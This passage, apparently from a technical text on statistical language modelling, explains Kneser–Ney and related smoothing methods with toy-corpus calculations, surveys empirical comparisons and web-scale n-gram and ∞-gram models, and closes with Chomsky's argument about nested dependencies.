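However often "San Francisco" occurs, it adds only 1 to N(•Francisco). The rest of the method is absolute discounting. (Kneser and Ney published a backoff version. Chen and Goodman derived the interpolated one used here.)

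The toy corpus has eight distinct bigrams. Two different words precede "sat" ("cat" and "dog"), and two precede the full stop ("sat" and "ran"). Each of the other four types has a single predecessor. So P(w) is 2/8 for "sat" and the full stop and 1/8 for the rest. The context "dog" occurs once with one successor, so with D = 0.75 the freed probability is 0.75, and

P(sat | dog) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/8 = 0.4375

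P(ran | dog) = 0 + 0.75 × 1/8 = 0.094

The table compares all six probabilities after "dog" under each method. Witten–Bell smoothing has the same row as Jelinek–Mercer with λ = 1/2, because "dog" occurs once and has one successor. Both, like absolute discounting, use raw word frequencies for the shorter context.

| Method | sat | . | the | cat | ran | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
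| Add-one | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Jelinek–Mercer, Witten–Bell | 0.583 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Absolute discounting | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Interpolated Kneser–Ney | 0.4375 | 0.1875 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Each row sums to 1, apart from rounding. The largest change between the last two rows is for "the". The word "the" is as common as the full stop but appears only after a full stop, so Kneser–Ney smoothing halves its probability after "dog".

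The model can now score the continuation "dog ran ." after "the", to which raw counts gave probability zero:

P(dog | the) = 0.25/3 + (0.75 × 2/3) × 1/8 = 0.146

P(. | ran) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/8 = 0.4375

The product with P(ran | dog) is 0.146 × 0.094 × 0.4375 = 0.0060, which is 7.39 bits, or 2.46 bits per token. The perplexity is 5.5. Add-one smoothing does slightly better on these three tokens, at 2.26 bits per token. With only six types, even a uniform guess needs just 2.58 bits per token, so adding one to every count does little harm here. It makes predictions far worse when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words.

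In a trigram model, the trigram level uses ordinary counts. The bigram level counts how many different words precede each bigram and subtracts its own discount. The single-word level does the same for each word, then mixes in the uniform distribution so that a vocabulary word missing from the training text still gets some probability.

### The constraint behind the formula

Kneser and Ney derived the count of preceding words from a requirement on the model as a whole. If we run a bigram model over all the contexts in the training text, it should predict each word as often, in total, as the word really occurred:

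Σ_v c(v) × P(w | v) = c(w)

where v runs over all the preceding words. This is a constraint on the marginal distribution, the overall frequency of w once we sum over what came before.

To see what it implies, put the formula for absolute discounting into the left-hand side but leave P(w) open. The discounted counts add up to c(w) − D × N(•w), because w loses D once for each different word before it. The shorter context gives back D × N(••) × P(w). So

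c(w) = c(w) − D × N(•w) + D × N(••) × P(w)

and the only solution is P(w) = N(•w)/N(••).

For example, "cat" and "sat" both occur twice in the toy corpus, but "cat" has one distinct predecessor and "sat" has two. Absolute discounting with raw word frequencies gives "cat" an expected total count of 2.25 and "sat" 1.5. Kneser–Ney smoothing subtracts 0.75 from the count of "cat" and 1.5 from that of "sat", then adds the same amounts back, so both totals are 2.

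Dobó (2017), in *Multi-D Kneser-Ney Smoothing Preserving the Original Marginal Distributions*, points out that Kneser-Ney smoothing is guaranteed to preserve these distributions only in bigram models, or in longer models whose second-highest level is left unsmoothed. The guarantee fails for any practical trigram model, which must smooth that level too.

*Language Modeling with Power Low Rank Ensembles* (Parikh, Dyer and colleagues, 2013) raises each bigram count to a power between 1 and 0 before adding up a word's total. Power 1 gives the word's ordinary count, and power 0 gives the number of different words that precede it, which is the Kneser–Ney count. In the paper's example, one word occurs four times after three different words, and another occurs five times, always after the same word. Their totals are 4 and 5 at power 1, 3.4 and 2.2 at power 0.5, and 3 and 1 at power 0. Combining tables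 of counts at intermediate powers with compressed versions of the count matrices gave models that behave like n-gram models with a fractional n. These models had lower perplexity than modified Kneser–Ney smoothing on large English and Russian text collections.

### Modified Kneser–Ney smoothing

A single discount of 0.75 takes too much from n-grams seen once. Chen and Goodman measured the ideal average discount for each count on up to 200 million words and found that it rises quickly over the lowest counts and then levels off. Their modified version of Kneser–Ney smoothing has three discounts, D₁ for n-grams seen once, D₂ for those seen twice and D₃₊ for the rest. We can tune them on held-out text or estimate them from the counts of counts:

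D₁ = 1 − 2Y n₂/n₁, D₂ = 2 − 3Y n₃/n₂, D₃₊ = 3 − 4Y n₄/n₃, where Y = n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂)

Substituting Y into the first formula gives D₁ = Y, which is Ney's estimate for the single discount. That estimate is therefore right for n-grams seen once, and the modification in effect allows larger discounts on higher counts.

Chen and Goodman left the distribution for the shorter context as it was. It still gives back the same amount for each different predecessor, although the model no longer takes the same amount from each, so the marginal constraint fails. In Dobó's small example with 86 bigrams, a word that occurred six times has an expected total of 6.63, and the end-of-sentence marker, which occurred 11 times, has 12.04. The repair is to weight each predecessor by the discount actually taken:

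P(w) = [D₁N₁(•w) + D₂N₂(•w) + D₃₊N₃₊(•w)] / [the same sum over all words]

where N₁(•w) is the number of words that precede w exactly once, and so on. This restores the totals, but on a standard test the repaired model did about as well as the unrepaired one. Goodman had argued that, under certain assumptions, any smoothing method that violates the constraint can be improved by making it comply. In practice, modified Kneser–Ney smoothing violates it and beats the original, and restoring it gains next to nothing. The constraint is a good derivation of the idea that predecessors matter more than occurrences, but exact compliance does not seem to be what makes the method work.

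### Chen and Goodman's comparison

Until the late 1990s, researchers had little basis for choosing among these methods. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) reprints the figures from Katz's original paper. On a single test set of 100 sentences, Katz's trigram model had a perplexity of 88, compared with 89 for Jelinek–Mercer smoothing and 91 for a third method. Differences this small on so little text could easily reverse on another sample.

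Chen and Goodman wrote their own versions of all the common methods and tested them on four collections.

| Collection | Kind of text | Words | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Various American sources | 1 million | 53,850 |
| North American Business | Newspapers and news agency | 243 million | 20,000 |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 3 million | 9,800 |
| Broadcast News | Television and radio news | 130 million | 50,000 |

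Training sets ranged from 100 sentences to ten million. Each test set had 2,500 sentences, about 50,000 words. An automatic search tuned the parameters on two more sets of that size. A badly chosen parameter could raise cross-entropy by anywhere from a few hundredths of a bit to more than a bit per word. The baseline was the simplest form of Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, with one λ for each level of the model.

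Modified Kneser–Ney smoothing performed best, followed by the original version, for every collection and training set size, and for both bigrams and trigrams. Katz and full Jelinek–Mercer smoothing generally came next. Jelinek–Mercer was better with little text and Katz with more. For trigrams on the two large news collections, Katz overtook Jelinek–Mercer somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 training sentences. Absolute discounting and the backoff form of Witten–Bell smoothing were weaker, though both were competitive with Katz on very large training sets. On small training sets, Witten–Bell was much worse than the baseline.

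Most of these results come from single runs. To check how much chance could have affected them, Chen and Goodman repeated some experiments ten times on separate stretches of text. On Broadcast News, the absolute scores varied about as much as the methods differed from one another, but the gaps between methods on the same text varied little, so the ranking is reliable. They also traced one odd cluster of bad results on Switchboard to a long passage that appeared twice in the training text.

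The best smoothing method often had a cross-entropy at least 0.2 bits per word lower than a mediocre one. When 20 of the trigram models were used in a speech recogniser, the error rate fell almost linearly with cross-entropy, by about 5.4 percentage points per bit. A 0.2-bit improvement therefore lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

### Why interpolation helps with low counts

Chen and Goodman then grouped the trigrams in a test text of about ten million words by how often each had occurred in the training data. For each group, they examined how much total probability a model gave the group and how well it divided that probability among the trigrams in it.

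Katz smoothing assigned close to the right total probability to trigrams at nearly every count, as expected from its Good–Turing discounts. But it divided the total badly among trigrams with low counts, as did backoff Witten–Bell smoothing, the other backoff method in this part of the comparison. A backoff model gives the same probability to two trigrams seen once in equally frequent contexts, even though a count of one is very weak evidence and the shorter context often helps identify which of the two occurred by chance.

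The toy corpus has such a pair in "sat" and "ran", which each follow "cat" once. With a discount of 0.75, a backoff model gives each a probability of 0.25/2 = 0.125. Interpolated Kneser–Ney smoothing adds a share of the shorter context's distribution, which raises the probabilities to 0.31 for "sat" and 0.22 for "ran". "Sat" has followed two different words, so it is more likely to be a regular successor.

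Interpolation does better on low counts but not always overall, because it tends to get the group totals slightly wrong. It did better overall with modified Kneser–Ney smoothing and worse with Witten–Bell. With absolute discounting, it did better on small training sets and worse on large ones.

Low counts matter even in large collections. When the yardstick model was trained on ten million sentences, about 40% of its total loss came from trigrams that had never occurred in the training data. Kneser–Ney smoothing had its largest lead on these trigrams, though it also did well on those with high counts. The yardstick model handled rare trigrams so badly that it usually did better when Chen and Goodman deleted every trigram seen only once. Modified Kneser–Ney smoothing did worse after such deletions, so it was getting useful information from trigrams seen only once.

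### The Pitman–Yor interpretation

Kneser–Ney smoothing was well motivated, but it did not follow from any explicit model of how text arises. Teh (2006) supplied one in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney*, using a random process called the Pitman–Yor process.

Picture a generator that picks each word in one of two ways. It either repeats a word it has already produced in the current context, or it draws a word afresh from the distribution for the next shorter context. Let t(hw) be the number of times it drew w afresh in context h, and t(h) the number of fresh draws in h altogether. The probability of the next word is then

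P(w | h) = [c(hw) − d × t(hw)]/[θ + c(h)] + [θ + d × t(h)]/[θ + c(h)] × P(w | h′)

The parameter d acts as a discount, and θ adjusts how likely the generator is to make a fresh draw. Only fresh draws count as evidence about the shorter context, because repetitions add no information about it. If the generator once drew "Francisco" after "San" and then repeated it 500 times, those 501 occurrences add only one observation of "Francisco" to the distribution over single words.

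We can't tell from a text which of its words were fresh draws, so a full Bayesian treatment averages over the possibilities by random sampling. Kneser–Ney smoothing amounts to a shortcut that sets θ to zero and assumes that the generator drew each word afresh exactly once in every context where it occurs. Then t(hw) is 1 and t(h) is N(h•), and the formula becomes interpolated Kneser–Ney with D = d. The total number of fresh draws of w across all contexts becomes N(•w).

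The interpretation also helps explain the three discounts. A word that occurs many times in a context has probably been drawn afresh more than once, so the total discount d × t(hw) should grow with the count, as D₁, D₂ and D₃₊ roughly do. Teh's full model did better than interpolated Kneser–Ney smoothing and about as well as the modified version, which is a modest gain given how much computation the sampling requires. Huang and Renals (2010), in *Power Law Discounting for N-gram Language Models*, proposed an approximation that avoids the sampling and needs about as much computation as Kneser–Ney smoothing. They tested it on transcribing meetings, with up to 211 million words of training text.

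### Stupid backoff

All these methods need discounts and normalising factors for millions of contexts. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues dropped both, in a method they called stupid backoff. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, give its rule as follows:

S(w | h) = c(hw)/c(h), if hw occurred

S(w | h) = 0.4 × S(w | h′), if it did not

The chain ends in the word's overall frequency. The method gives scores to unseen n-grams without lowering the scores of those that occurred, so the scores need not sum to 1. After "dog" in the toy corpus, "sat" keeps its full score of 1 and the other five types share 0.4 × 10/12 = 0.33, so the total is 1.33. The letter S marks these as scores rather than probabilities. They can rank candidate words, but a cross-entropy computed from them is not comparable with that of a model whose probabilities sum to 1.

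Magnusson and colleagues used stupid-backoff scores in a way that doesn't depend on what the scores add up to. They counted sequences of up to six tokens in a large training collection and stored the most frequent next tokens for each context, along with their scores. During training, a transformer looks up the current context in this table. It takes the vectors that its own output layer uses for the listed tokens, weights them by their scores, and adds the result to its input. For models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, an ordinary transformer would have needed 46% to 89% more computation to reach the same loss. The gain on downstream tasks was smaller, equivalent to 6% to 56% more computation. The table takes up to 797 gigabytes, but it can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarcer memory of its graphics processors.

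### Smoothing as a regulariser for neural models

Neural networks don't store counts, so none of these formulas applies to them directly. They can still overfit, and a common remedy is label smoothing, which penalises the network for straying too far from a uniform distribution over the next token. In *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024) noted that this closely resembles adding a constant to every count. They set out to turn the better smoothing methods into similar penalties, known as regularisers.

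For an n-gram model, their theorem equates label smoothing of strength γ with adding γ/V to every count (V here includes an end-of-text marker). This is correct if the penalty enters the objective once for each distinct context. In the objective they print, as in ordinary label smoothing, it enters once for each token. The amount added to each count is then γ × c(h)/V, which grows with the frequency of the context, and the best model is

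P(w | h) = [1/(1 + γ)] × c(hw)/c(h) + [γ/(1 + γ)] × 1/V

Label smoothing is Jelinek–Mercer interpolation with the uniform distribution, using the same weight in every context. In common contexts, it changes the count-based estimates considerably more than add-one smoothing, which barely changes them.

Their general construction works for any method. Smooth the n-gram counts, and compare the resulting distribution with the unsmoothed one. Some sequences have gained probability and others have lost it. Training a network on the smoothed distribution is equivalent to training it on the original text with two extra terms, one that rewards probability on the gainers and one that discourages it on the losers. Malagutti and colleagues gave each term its own adjustable strength. (Their printed formula adds both terms, although the algebra requires subtracting the second, so the regularisers they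 tested may not match the smoothing methods exactly.)

They tried this with bigram counts on two small tasks, predicting English Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) and translating German into English. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, and a higher score is better.

| Regulariser | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | BLEU, translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147.1 | 32.9 |
| Add-λ (label smoothing) | 142.1 | 33.2 |
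| Good–Turing | 141.9 | 33.4 |
| Jelinek–Mercer | 137.4 | 33.7 |
| Katz | 142.7 | 33.2 |
| Kneser–Ney | 142.3 | 33.4 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, and every regulariser beat the unregularised network by a statistically significant margin. The best one, Jelinek–Mercer, gained about 0.1 bits per token, half of which label smoothing already achieves. The ranking is quite different from Chen and Goodman's. Kneser–Ney smoothing has no advantage here, perhaps because a network already generalises across contexts, so a good rule for unseen bigrams helps it less. The Jelinek–Mercer regulariser also had a tuning parameter that Kneser–Ney lacked. Malagutti and colleagues caution that most of their experiments used small datasets and that the improvement may not justify the added computation.

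## How far do longer contexts and more data take an n-gram model?

With good smoothing, a model can use a long context when that context's counts are informative and rely on shorter contexts otherwise. Goodman measured how much each extra word of context helps such a model. He trained word models of orders 1 through 10 and order 20 on four amounts of North American business news, from 100,000 to 284 million words.

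### From bigrams to 20-grams

How much longer contexts and more data helped depended on the smoothing method. Katz smoothing did best at around n = 3 and got worse beyond that, because longer contexts produce more n-grams with a count of one, which it handles badly. For 5-gram models, the difference between methods is large even with much more text. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) lists 5-gram perplexities of 79.9 with Katz smoothing and 67.6 with Kneser–Ney smoothing on a benchmark of about a billion words, a difference of 0.24 bits per word.

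In Goodman's tests on the full training text, n-gram models with interpolated Kneser–Ney smoothing kept improving up to 20-grams, but the gains soon became tiny.

| Change in order | Gain in bits per word | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.06 | 4.1% |
| 5 to 6 | 0.02 | 1.4% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.01 | 0.7% |

Goodman thought the first gain might be important but the other two were too small to matter in practice. With 100,000 words of training text, the curve was already flat at trigrams.

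The curve flattens at a longer context when there is more text to count, so the flattening can't be a property of English alone. Six words of context are only about 33 characters, and neural models still improve with more context at 10,000 characters.

Memory was another obstacle. A 5-gram model is at least twice the size of a trigram model, and practical systems had to delete many of their 4-grams and 5-grams, which lost part of the gain. Goodman avoided this by first scanning the test and held-out text for the counts the experiment would need, then storing only those. In checks, this method gave the same scores as a complete model, but it works only if the test text is known in advance.

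### Getting more from the same text

Goodman also tested several additions to the n-gram model, and their gains give an idea of what the plain model misses.

A plain 5-gram model can use a context only if the same words appear in the same order in the training text. If that text contains "show Stan a good time" but nothing about showing John a good time, the model predicts the word after "show John a good" from "a good" alone, which makes "time" much less likely. A skipping model leaves out one of the context words, so "show … a good" matches both sentences. Goodman mixed several such contexts with the ordinary 5-gram. The gain peaked at about 10 million words of training text, presumably because exact matches become more common with more text. The word immediately before the predicted word was by far the most important to keep. Skipping can achieve more in a much larger model. Chelba lists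 a skipping model with a perplexity of 52.9 on the billion-word benchmark, 0.35 bits per word better than the Kneser–Ney 5-gram, but with almost 19 times as many parameters.

Word classes address a different weakness, which is that the model treats all words as unrelated. If "party on Wednesday" and "party on Friday" occur in the training text, "party on Tuesday" ought to be plausible too. With "Tuesday" in a class of weekdays, the prediction has two steps:

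P(Tuesday | party on) = P(WEEKDAY | party on) × P(Tuesday | party on, WEEKDAY)

Splitting a word's probability into the probability of its class and the probability of the word given that class and the context changes nothing if the probabilities are exact, but the class probability is much easier to estimate from sparse counts. A program formed the classes by searching for the grouping that gave the lowest perplexity. A word may need one class when it is being predicted and another when it is part of the context. For example, "a" and "an" follow much the same words, but very few words can follow both. The best class model gained about 0.2 bits per word with the smallest training texts and only 0.1 with the largest, as expected, since classes help by making up for missing data.

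Writers repeat themselves, but a plain trigram model gives a rare name the same probability on its tenth appearance in an article as on its first if the two preceding words are the same. Caching addresses this by mixing the main model with a small n-gram model built from the earlier part of the same document. It gave the largest gain of any single technique on small and medium training texts, and a cache of trigrams had nearly twice the potential of a cache of single words. In speech recognition, caching did not reduce the number of wrong words, because the cache was built from the recogniser's own output, including its mistakes.

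Sentence mixtures sort the training sentences into types, such as stock-market reports full of numbers or stories about promotions, and build a model for each. The probability of a new sentence is a weighted average over the types. The gain from this method grew with the data, from 0.1 bits per word with 100,000 words of training text to nearly 0.3 with 284 million. With 32 types and the full training text, the gain was 0.27 bits per word for trigrams but 0.18 for 5-grams, which suggests that two more words of context capture about a third of what the mixtures contribute.

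Goodman combined all these techniques and compared the result with a Katz trigram model. The combined model's entropy was one bit per word lower with 100,000 words of training text, which gave the paper its title, and about 0.76 bits lower (a 41% reduction in perplexity) with 284 million. It would have been roughly 32 times the size of a standard trigram model. On a version of the large news collection without punctuation, it reduced perplexity by 38%, but a speech recogniser using it without the cache made only 8.9% fewer word errors. Goodman wrote that the one-bit gain had no real-world value because, with so little training text, most of the improvement came from caching.

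### Counts from the web

The other way to improve an n-gram model is to count more text. Yuret (2006), in *using google as language model*, roughly estimates that a typical English noun appears once in every 10,000 to 50,000 words. Seeing it a thousand times can therefore take 50 million words, the equivalent of 250 novels or two and a half years of the *Wall Street Journal*.

Google went from training texts of at most a few billion words to a trillion words of public web pages, according to Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006). Machine translation was one of the main uses for these models. A translation system needs a model of the target language to choose between possible wordings, and it can train that model on any text in the language, translated or not. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) spread the training over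 many machines and used up to 2 trillion tokens, producing models with up to 300 billion n-grams. The translation system could use the model while building a sentence, so it did not need a second pass to rerank finished translations.

Brants and colleagues introduced stupid backoff because Kneser–Ney smoothing took too much computation on very large training texts. They found that the quality of stupid backoff approached that of Kneser–Ney smoothing as the training text grew. This is plausible because, with more training text, fewer n-grams in a new sentence have low or zero counts, and the choice of smoothing method matters most for those n-grams. Translation also only requires ranking candidates, so it matters little that stupid backoff's scores do not sum to 1.

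The computing requirements turned out to be a temporary problem. Seven years later, Heafield reported in *Estimating Large Language Models with KenLM* building a 5-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing on one machine from 975 billion tokens of web text, without deleting any n-grams. Removing repeated sentences had reduced the text by nearly half, from over 1,800 billion tokens. The model has 500 billion distinct n-grams, about one for every two tokens of text. Language models built from this web collection raised translation quality by 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points, depending on the language.

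Figures for Google's voice search show how coverage and perplexity change with model size. The models were trained on 230 billion words of typed search queries, with a vocabulary of a million words. Chelba reports what share of the n-grams in new queries each model contained.

| Order | N-grams stored | Longest n-grams found | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, heavily pruned | 15 million | 47% | 190 |
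| 3, complete | 7.7 billion | 97% | 132 |
| 5, lightly pruned | 12.7 billion | 77% | 108 |

Storing about 500 times as many trigrams gained 0.53 bits per word, and going from trigrams to 5-grams gained another 0.29. Both gains are large compared with those in Goodman's experiments, where going from 4-grams to 5-grams gained only 0.06 bits. But queries are short and people often repeat them, so coverage would be lower on ordinary prose. Here recognition errors fell closely in step with perplexity, as long as the vocabulary and training text stayed the same.

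### The ∞-gram

All these models fix n in advance. Liu and colleagues removed this limit with the ∞-gram. To predict the next token, it searches its training text for the whole preceding context. If that never occurs, it drops the earliest token and searches again, until it finds a match. It then estimates the next token's probabilities from the raw counts of the tokens that follow the matched text in training. The effective n is the length of the match plus one.

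Suppose the training text is the toy corpus used earlier, "the cat sat . the cat ran . the dog sat .", and the text so far is "we saw the dog". The longest ending of this text that appears in the corpus is "the dog", which occurs once, followed by "sat". The effective n is 3, and the ∞-gram gives "sat" a probability of 1 and every other token a probability of 0.

The ∞-gram shortens the context only when the context has not occurred, whereas ordinary backoff also shortens it when the context has occurred but the particular next token has not followed it. Without discounts, the probabilities in ordinary backoff can sum to more than 1, as they do in stupid backoff. The ∞-gram chooses its context before considering any next token, so its probabilities always sum to 1 without discounting. However, it does no smoothing once it finds a match, even if the match occurred only once.

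### Counting with a suffix array

Tables of counts for every possible n would be too large to store. A 5-gram table alone for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. Liu and colleagues instead stored the text itself with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", counting positions from 0, the suffix array is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4.

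| Rank | Text from this position to the end | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

Only the last column (6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5) needs to be stored, because the rest can be read off the string. All occurrences of a sequence are next to each other in the list because they start with the same letters. The sequence "a" takes up ranks 1 to 4, so it occurs four times, while "ab" occurs once, at rank 3. To predict the letter after "caa", the ∞-gram searches for "caa" and finds nothing, then searches for "aa" and finds it only at rank 2. The next letter there is "b", so "b" gets a probability of 1.

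Since the list is in order, a program can find the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the search range. A trillion entries need only about 40 halvings. The index takes 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the list. For the collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index is about 10 terabytes, much smaller than the 5-gram table, and covers sequences of every length. Building it took two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. Counting a sequence's occurrences takes about 20 milliseconds on average, whether the sequence has five tokens or a thousand.

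The full index combines four collections with a total of 5 trillion tokens. The collections overlap, since RedPajama includes a version of C4, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. The prediction experiments used less than the full index, with 360 billion tokens from the Pile for measuring accuracy and at most 1.8 trillion tokens for mixing with neural models.

### How often the longest match is right

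Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram on 50 documents from each source in the Pile's validation set, using up to 1,024 tokens from each document. They counted a prediction as agreeing with the human text if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. This slightly understates how often the model's first choice is correct, because a token can be the first choice with a probability of, say, 0.4.

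The ∞-gram agreed with the text on 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same data. Agreement was above 75% when the effective n was 16 or more. The median effective n was 7, so the ∞-gram used more context than a 5-gram model can for at least half of the tokens. The tokens are pieces of words, and many of the successes come from completing a word or name that has already begun. For example, the model gets the rest right when given the beginning of "hippopotamus" or the "Tr" of "educated at Trinity College". It is much worse at predicting the first piece of a name, because that depends on knowing what the text is about.

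The 47% agreement rate does not measure how badly the ∞-gram fails on the other tokens, so it can't be converted into bits per token and compared with the scores of smoothed models. For more than half of all tokens, the matched context had only one successor in the training text, so the ∞-gram gave that successor a probability of 1. That prediction was correct 75% of the time. In the other 25% of cases, the ∞-gram gave the actual token a probability of zero. At least one token in eight therefore had an infinite loss, and Liu and colleagues did not try to calculate a perplexity for the ∞-gram alone.

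The result also depends on how much text the test documents share with the training data. If a copy of a test document were in the index, the ∞-gram could reproduce it. Liu and colleagues removed any training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occurred in the evaluation text, which eliminated 0.6% of the Pile's documents. This filter catches copies, but it would keep a long email thread that quotes a short test email in full, because the quotation is only a small part of the thread. People do quote and reuse text, so it is also debatable what should count as contamination.

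The mean effective n in the validation set was 9.1, which implies an average match of 8.1 tokens. That is much longer than the 4.7 tokens Merrill and colleagues found for documents written after the Pile was compiled. The two studies used different kinds of documents and may have tokenized them differently, but the gap suggests that 47% would be too optimistic for new text.

### Mixing the ∞-gram with a neural model

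A neural model gives every token some probability, so mixing it with the ∞-gram removes the zeros:

P(next token) = λ × P(∞-gram) + (1 − λ) × P(neural)

Liu and colleagues tuned two values of λ on validation text, one for contexts with a single known successor and one for all others. Suppose that λ is 0.3 and the neural model gives the actual token a probability of 0.1. If the ∞-gram gives that token a probability of 1, the mixture gives it 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, which lowers the loss by 1.9 bits. If the ∞-gram gives a different token a probability of 1, the mixture gives the actual token 0.07, which raises the loss by 0.5 bits. Being right three times out of four is enough for the ∞-gram to lower the loss on average. But if the neural model had already given the token 0.95, a correct ∞-gram would lower the loss by only 0.02 bits. The mixture therefore helps most where the neural model does badly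 and the ∞-gram does not. Even on the tokens to which Llama 2 gave very low probabilities, the ∞-gram agreed with the text more than 20% of the time.

The table gives some of the results. All the test text is from the Pile, and the last row uses only the Pile's emails from Enron, an energy company.

| Neural model | Text indexed for the ∞-gram | Perplexity alone | Perplexity mixed | Bits saved per token |
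|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 0.56 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Pile | 8.61 | 7.36 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Pile | 4.65 | 4.20 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Pile and RedPajama | 4.65 | 3.95 | 0.24 |
| SILO, 1.3 billion, on Enron emails | Pile | 15.71 | 4.85 | 1.70 |

(GPT-2 and GPT-Neo share a vocabulary. Llama 2 and SILO each have their own, so their perplexities are not comparable with the others.)

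The paper's headline claim that the ∞-gram reduces perplexity by up to 73% comes from the last row. That percentage measures how much of the distance to a perfect perplexity of 1 the mixture closes. The ordinary reduction, from 15.71 to 4.85, is 69%. This result is an extreme case because this version of SILO had trained only on public-domain text, which is very unlike office email, while the ∞-gram had other Enron emails in its index. For the largest Llama 2 model, the gain by the paper's measure was 12% with the Pile and 19% with both collections. The 13-billion-parameter version, mixed with an ∞-gram built from both, reached a perplexity of 4.42, better than the 70-billion-parameter model alone.

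GPT-2 gained much more than GPT-Neo, although GPT-2 was slightly larger. GPT-Neo had trained on the Pile and GPT-2 had not, so the text in the index was new to GPT-2. An index of only the part of the Pile that came from the same source as the test text worked about as well as an index of the whole Pile. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from access to closely related documents, and less from long contexts. Each doubling of the index's size added roughly the same gain.

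Earlier attempts to mix n-gram models with neural networks had given inconsistent results. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which a 5-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing improved a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and another in which n-gram models barely improved transformers. Their own mixture had lower perplexity than two methods that look up related passages in a store of text, but the comparison favoured the ∞-gram because its index was at least 300 times as large as those stores.

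### New articles and generated text

To check whether leftover overlap explained the gains, Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles added between April and August 2023, after both collections had been compiled. Simple mixing closed between 0% and 6% of the gap to a perfect perplexity, depending on the month, compared with 23% for the same model and index on the Pile's test set. The drop shows that the large gains do not automatically extend to new writing, but it does not isolate the effect of overlap, because Wikipedia is only one of the Pile's many sources.

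The mixture did better when a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) replaced the two fixed weights and set λ separately for each prediction, based on the length of the match and how often each shorter ending of the context had occurred. This closed between 3% and 20% of the distance. The comparison with fixed weights is inexact, because the neural model's own perplexity differs between the two sets of results (5.64 and 5.86 for April, for example). Still, varying the weight makes sense, because a match of 16 tokens is much better evidence than a match of three.

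Although the mixture lowered perplexity, Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it might not help with open-ended text generation and could even harm it. The ∞-gram sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token, which becomes part of the context during generation and disrupts the text that follows. When the model is scored on existing text, such a mistake adds a fraction of a bit to the loss, and the next prediction starts from the correct context.

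## Which features of English lie beyond an n-gram model?

Goodman's smoothed n-gram models gained almost nothing from contexts longer than five words, yet some rules of English connect words that are much further apart. Noam Chomsky concluded in the 1950s that no n-gram model could be a grammar of English, however large n was. Some of his arguments are about which sentences a model can generate and have little bearing on how well it predicts text.

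### Nested dependencies

*Three Models for the Description of Language* (Chomsky, 1956) considers finite-state processes, which have a fixed number of internal states and produce a word each time they move from one state to the next. An n-gram model is a special case in which the state is the last n−1 tokens. Other finite-state processes can carry information over any distance. One of Chomsky's examples produces strings such as "abba" and "cbbbc", in which the last letter must match the first, however many b's come between them. Three states are enough to enforce the match, but no n-gram model can do it, because a long enough run of b's fills its whole context.

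English is harder still, because one dependency can sit inside another. Chomsky's examples were "if … then", "either … or" and the agreement between a subject and its verb. This sentence nests all three:

If either the men who said it are arriving or Ann is leaving, then we wait.

| First word | Word that depends on it | Smallest n that covers both |
|---|---|---|
| men | are | 5 |
| either | or | 9 |
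| If | then | 15 |

(The comma counts as a token.)

Nested pairs such as "if ... then" and "either ... or" close in reverse order, like brackets. A sentence can open m of these pairs in 2^m ways, and each requires a different series of "then" and "or" to close it. A process with fewer than 2^m states must be in the same state after two different series of openings. It then allows the same continuations after both, so it either produces a wrong ending for one of them or misses a correct one. Since English grammar sets no limit on m, no finite number of states is enough.

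### Exact generation and prediction

The proof depends on unlimited nesting. Chomsky conceded that a finite-state grammar would be possible if nesting had a fixed limit, but thought it would be too complex to be of much use, little better than a list of sentences. Kornai, in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, argues that human languages are finite-state, with few enough states for a computer to handle. But he also concludes that they are not locally testable, which means that the short sequences in a sentence do not determine whether it is grammatical, so n-gram models would still not be adequate grammars.

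A smoothed n-gram model gives every sequence some probability, so it can never generate only the sentences of English. Its purpose is to predict what people write, and how much missing a rule harms its predictions depends on how often the rule matters. Even a single clause inside another can be rare in the relevant position. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, found that sentences showing a learner which auxiliary verb to move to the front of a question, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", made up about 0.22% of their collection of transcribed speech and simple texts. An earlier estimate for speech to children was below 0.1%. Deeper nesting is presumably rarer.

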